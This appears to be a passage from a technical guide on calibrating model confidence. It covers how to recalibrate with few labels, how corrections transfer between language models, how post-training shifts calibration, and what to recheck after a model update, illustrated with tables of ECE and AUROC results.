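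Grouping answers by the model's reasoning showed calibration errors that grouping by topic had missed. Among answers about computer security with a confidence of 70% to 80%, the average confidence was 76% and 75% of answers were right. But only 50% were right where the model had seriously considered several answers, compared with 91% of the rest. On a new task with more of these doubtful cases, the model's confidence would have been too high on average. Across four question sets, adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%.

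Fedorova and colleagues suggest that signs in the reasoning may carry over to new tasks better than topics do. They report that predictors based on reasoning transferred well, though each did best on the set it came from. They acknowledge that the method needs labelled data representative of the intended use. The model they tested answered 83% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam, and 21% on PopQA. Confidences from MMLU would stay calibrated on PopQA only if uncertain reasoning led to right answers equally often on both, which seems unlikely given the gap in accuracy.

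All of these methods replace missing answers with an assumption about what has stayed the same. Checking a few answers from the new task is usually safer, and even a small number can help a lot. For normal errors, a multiplier based on 50 cases has a standard error of about 10%, which is small compared with the factor of 1.9 in the earlier example. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled answers brought large improvements in ECE. Srey and colleagues tried as few as eight. A correction fitted to eight labelled answers from the same dataset gave an average ECE of 0.15 on TriviaQA and 0.14 on SciQ. These results fall between those of the better and the worse correction borrowed from the other datasets, which used all the available labels.

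A flexible rule fitted to such a small sample can take the wrong shape. With eight labels from TriviaQA, the ECE improved but the AUROC fell by 0.07. The ECE can also be low when a correction has learned almost nothing. When Srey and colleagues corrupted half of the training labels for TriviaQA, the ECE improved by 0.23, compared with 0.17 for clean labels. A rule that learns little from its labels gives every answer much the same confidence, and its ECE is low whenever that confidence happens to be near the overall accuracy. The AUROC or the Brier score is therefore worth checking as well.

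Easy tasks need more labels than hard ones because mistakes on them are rare. Fifty random answers from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K would include about nine wrong ones, but fifty from Qwen3-8B only about two. Ma and colleagues suggest including more wrong answers in the sample. This saves labels, but it makes the sample's accuracy lower than the task's, so by Bayes' rule a correction fitted to the sample will make the confidences too low. To avoid this, one has to weight the answers back to their true proportions or adjust the shift afterwards.

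When there are few labels for the new task, it is often best to keep part of the old correction. For the first three models in the table of Platt scaling constants, one could keep the slope from GSM8K and use a few dozen labelled GSMHard answers to estimate only the shift, which is a single number rather than a whole curve. If the AUROC on the labelled answers is clearly lower than on the old task, the slope has probably changed too, and the old correction is no longer a good starting point.

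## Using a calibration from one model on another

When a laboratory replaces a prediction model, the old correction may not work for the new model, even though the task and test cases stay the same. The correction converts the old model's raw uncertainties into realistic ones, and a new model with equally large errors may have quite different raw uncertainties.

Suppose two ensembles of neural networks predict the same molecular energies, both with typical errors of 0.6. The raw spread between members is 0.2 in the first ensemble and 0.5 in the second, so the correct multiplier is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the first and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the second. Applying the first ensemble's multiplier to the second gives an uncertainty of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is 2.5 times too large, and a mean squared z-score of 0.16. Applying the second's multiplier to the first gives 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, which is 2.5 times too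 small, and a mean squared z-score of 6.25. With no correction, the second ensemble's uncertainties are too small by a factor of only 1.2.

### Why equally accurate models differ

An ensemble's spread depends on how its members were trained. Networks trained on different random subsets of the data usually disagree more than networks trained on the same data with different initial weights. Errors that all the members share add nothing to the spread.

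The same token probability can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

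GPT-4 was also the stronger model, but calibration can differ even between models with nearly the same accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options. They measured token confidence as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all valid letters, and verbal confidence by asking the model to state a number.

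| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token confidence | ECE, verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 |

Qwen and Mistral were almost equally accurate, but the ECE of Qwen's token confidence was two and a half times Mistral's. Every model's verbal confidence averaged between about 85% and 98%, which was 60 to 78 percentage points above its accuracy. Mistral's token confidence was the second-best calibrated and its verbal confidence the second-worst, so the choice of signal affects which model looks better calibrated. On four easier sets of questions, verbal confidence was often no worse calibrated than token confidence.

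Two models with the same accuracy and the same confidences can need different corrections because they fail on different cases. Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions, 500 with 90% confidence and 500 with 60%, and gets 750 right. The first model is right 450 times at 90% and 300 times at 60%, so it is calibrated. The second is right 375 times at each level, so its ECE is 0.15, and the best correction assigns every answer 75% confidence. Applying that correction to the first model would leave its ECE at zero but reduce its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.50.

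### What further training changes

An updated version of a model can differ from the old one just as much. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) is the usual example of how this later training affects calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites it as evidence that the later training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes.

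*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) explains why the first stage should produce calibrated models. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the right answer, is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment, based only on its confidence, can reduce its loss. It conjectures that training on next-token prediction removes these easy improvements if the model can predict which answers it is likely to give. This condition is more plausible for a question about the capital of France than for one that needs many steps of reasoning. Later training usually has a different objective, so there is less reason to expect the model to stay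 calibrated.

Further training can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that handle both images and text before and after fine-tuning. Calibration got worse on some data sets but improved on more.

Much depends on what the training rewards. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems in several ways and measured its verbal confidence on eight mathematical and eight general question sets.

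| Further training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.344 | 45% | 0.469 |
| Reward for correct answers | 64% | 0.315 | 44% | 0.515 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 65% | 0.145 | 44% | 0.312 |
| Same reward, after practice with varied confidences | 67% | 0.086 | 46% | 0.182 |

The reward for calibration subtracts (c − z)² from the score, where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.33 at a confidence of 90% and 0.24 at 60%, so stating the accurate confidence gives the highest expected score. But a model can learn only from the confidences it states during training. Before this training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than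 5% of their answers. For the last row of the table, the model was first fine-tuned on its own answers, relabelled with a wide range of realistic confidences.

A correction fitted before any of this training would be wrong afterwards. In mathematics, the original model's confidence was about 34 percentage points too high on average. Lowering the best-calibrated version's confidence by the same amount would make it badly underconfident.

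Further training can also change how well confidence ranks answers. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, each with a different method. The first learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and the second was rewarded for correct answers. The third was trained by distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's probabilities at each token.

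Li and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. They tested whether confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve. They also sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a vote among all the answers with a vote among the most confident 10%.

| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all answers vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
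|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Rewards | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After training with rewards, the model was usually more confident before problems it went on to fail than before those it solved. Two of the four test sets have only 30 problems each, so their averages are rough, but on MATH500, which has 500 problems, the AUROC fell from 0.613 to 0.255. A correction that preserves the order of the confidences cannot fix this reversal. The same version's confidence after reasoning was the only one that clearly improved the vote, so someone using the old signal might need to measure confidence at a different point.

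### Exchanging corrections between Llama and Qwen

Ma and colleagues tested directly whether one model can use another's correction. They fitted corrections to the answer-token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, then exchanged them without changing the set of questions. These are the resulting ECEs:

| Correction | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
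| None | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.062 | 0.298 |
| Isotonic, own | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.019 | 0.077 |
| Isotonic, other model's | 0.624 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.113 |
| Temperature, own | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.044 | 0.131 |
| Temperature, other model's | 0.824 | 0.304 | 0.062 | 0.295 |

On GSMHard, applying each model's corrections to the other improved calibration, although Llama's temperature made almost no difference to Qwen. On GSM8K, Llama's corrections left Qwen's calibration about the same, but Qwen's corrections made Llama's calibration far worse.

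Llama's ECE of 0.824 equals its accuracy on GSM8K, 82.4%, which means that its confidence had fallen to almost zero on nearly every answer. Qwen needs a temperature of 3.90 on GSM8K because its raw confidence is so close to 100%, whereas Llama needs 1.82. At 3.90, very little of Llama's probability remains on the token it chose.

Isotonic regression has a similar problem. Llama's average raw confidence on GSM8K is about 99%, which would be unusually low for Qwen. The curve fitted to Qwen therefore lowers Llama's average confidence to about 20%.

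The improvement on GSMHard is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. Qwen's temperature again reduced Llama's average confidence to about 5%. This counts as an improvement only because Llama's accuracy there, 35%, is closer to 5% than to its raw average confidence of 97%. Qwen's isotonic curve did better, with an ECE of 0.095, but when Ma and colleagues applied the same curve to Llama on GSM8K, the ECE was 0.345. The curve probably gives Llama an average confidence of a little under 50% on both sets, which happens to be much closer to its accuracy on GSMHard than on GSM8K.

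Ma and colleagues advise matching calibration data to both the model and the difficulty of the task, and their figures support this.

### One calibrator for many models

A calibrator that doesn't use a model's own confidence avoids the problem of different scales. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate small model trained to read a question and an answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. It was trained on 32,419 answers from seven language models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to 20 sets of questions. It had an AUROC of 0.862 on those seven models' answers to new questions.

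Hayes and colleagues then applied the calibrator unchanged to thirteen models from eight organisations, none of which had supplied training answers. Its ability to rank answers transferred well, with a mean AUROC of 0.814 and a range from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AUROC was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the calibrator was trained.

The calibration did not carry over to the four new models for which Hayes and colleagues report ECE, all of which are open. Their overall ECE was 0.259, compared with 0.131 for four of the models used in training. Fitting isotonic regression to 100 labelled answers reduced the new models' ECE to 0.058, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.076. The paper gives no ECE for the other nine new models, so it does not show whether the probabilities are well calibrated for models such as GPT-6 Astra.

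A difference in accuracy probably explains much of the shift. About 52% of the answers in the main test were right, but LLaMA-3.1-8B, another of the new models, got only 21% right on a set of hard questions. If only the overall accuracy changes, then by Bayes' rule a score that corresponds to 50% accuracy in the main test corresponds to about 20% on the hard questions, and the AUROC stays the same.

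A calibrator can also raise its AUROC a lot by recognising which questions are hard, because accuracy ranged from 17% to 88% across the 20 sets of questions. Within single sets, the average AUROC was 0.793. To remove the effect of difficulty altogether, Hayes and colleagues took 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly, and compared only answers to the same question. The AUROC was then 0.726, so the calibrator also detects something in the answers themselves. Recognising difficulty probably helps it transfer to other models, since many questions are hard for most models.

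The calibrator's performance also depended on which models' answers it was trained on. When it was trained on answers from only the four strongest models, its mean AUROC on eleven new models was 0.649. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised this to 0.778, and adding two more of the less capable models raised it to 0.814. A calibrator trained only on the best models may therefore work poorly on a less capable one.

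### What to recheck when the model changes

The first check is whether the software still reads the answers and confidences correctly. Karmakar and Chatterjee used a grader that read the first character of each response. When they asked five models to reason before answering school science questions, average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Searching the same responses for the final answer gave 76%. Replacing a model that answers at once with one that reasons first could cause the same failure. Stated confidences can also become unreadable. With one wording of the question, Mistral-7B gave a usable number for only 0.2% of a set of film reviews.

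The definition of confidence has to stay the same as well. In one test of Mistral-7B, the ECE was 0.891 when confidence was the raw probability of the chosen answer, and 0.066 when that probability was divided by the total probability of all valid answers. An update that appears to ruin calibration may only have changed which of these two probabilities the software records as confidence.

The next step is to test the calibration on labelled cases, ideally the same ones for the old model and the new, so that a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. Numerical predictions take little extra work because the old reference values still apply. Free-text answers need grading again because the new model will have written different ones. With 100 answers and an expected accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the test would probably detect a fall to 70% but not one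 to 77%.

It helps to check the ranking before the level of the probabilities. Hayes and colleagues recommend refitting the correction if the ranking has held up but the probabilities have shifted, and fine-tuning their calibrator if the ranking has also got worse. Someone who relies on the model's own confidence could instead look for another signal, as with the model that Li and colleagues trained with rewards. The cases used to refit a correction cannot also test it, so someone with 200 labelled cases might use 100 to refit and 100 to test.

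Any rule that uses the confidences also needs checking when the model changes. If a hospital sends every scan with a confidence below 80% to a doctor, switching to a new model can double the doctors' workload or let more mistakes through, even if the new model is more accurate.

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so users should record the exact version where they can and regularly retest the model on a small labelled set. A sudden change in average confidence is a useful warning that requires no labels. But a steady average does not justify keeping the old correction, since two models can be equally confident and differ widely in accuracy, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.
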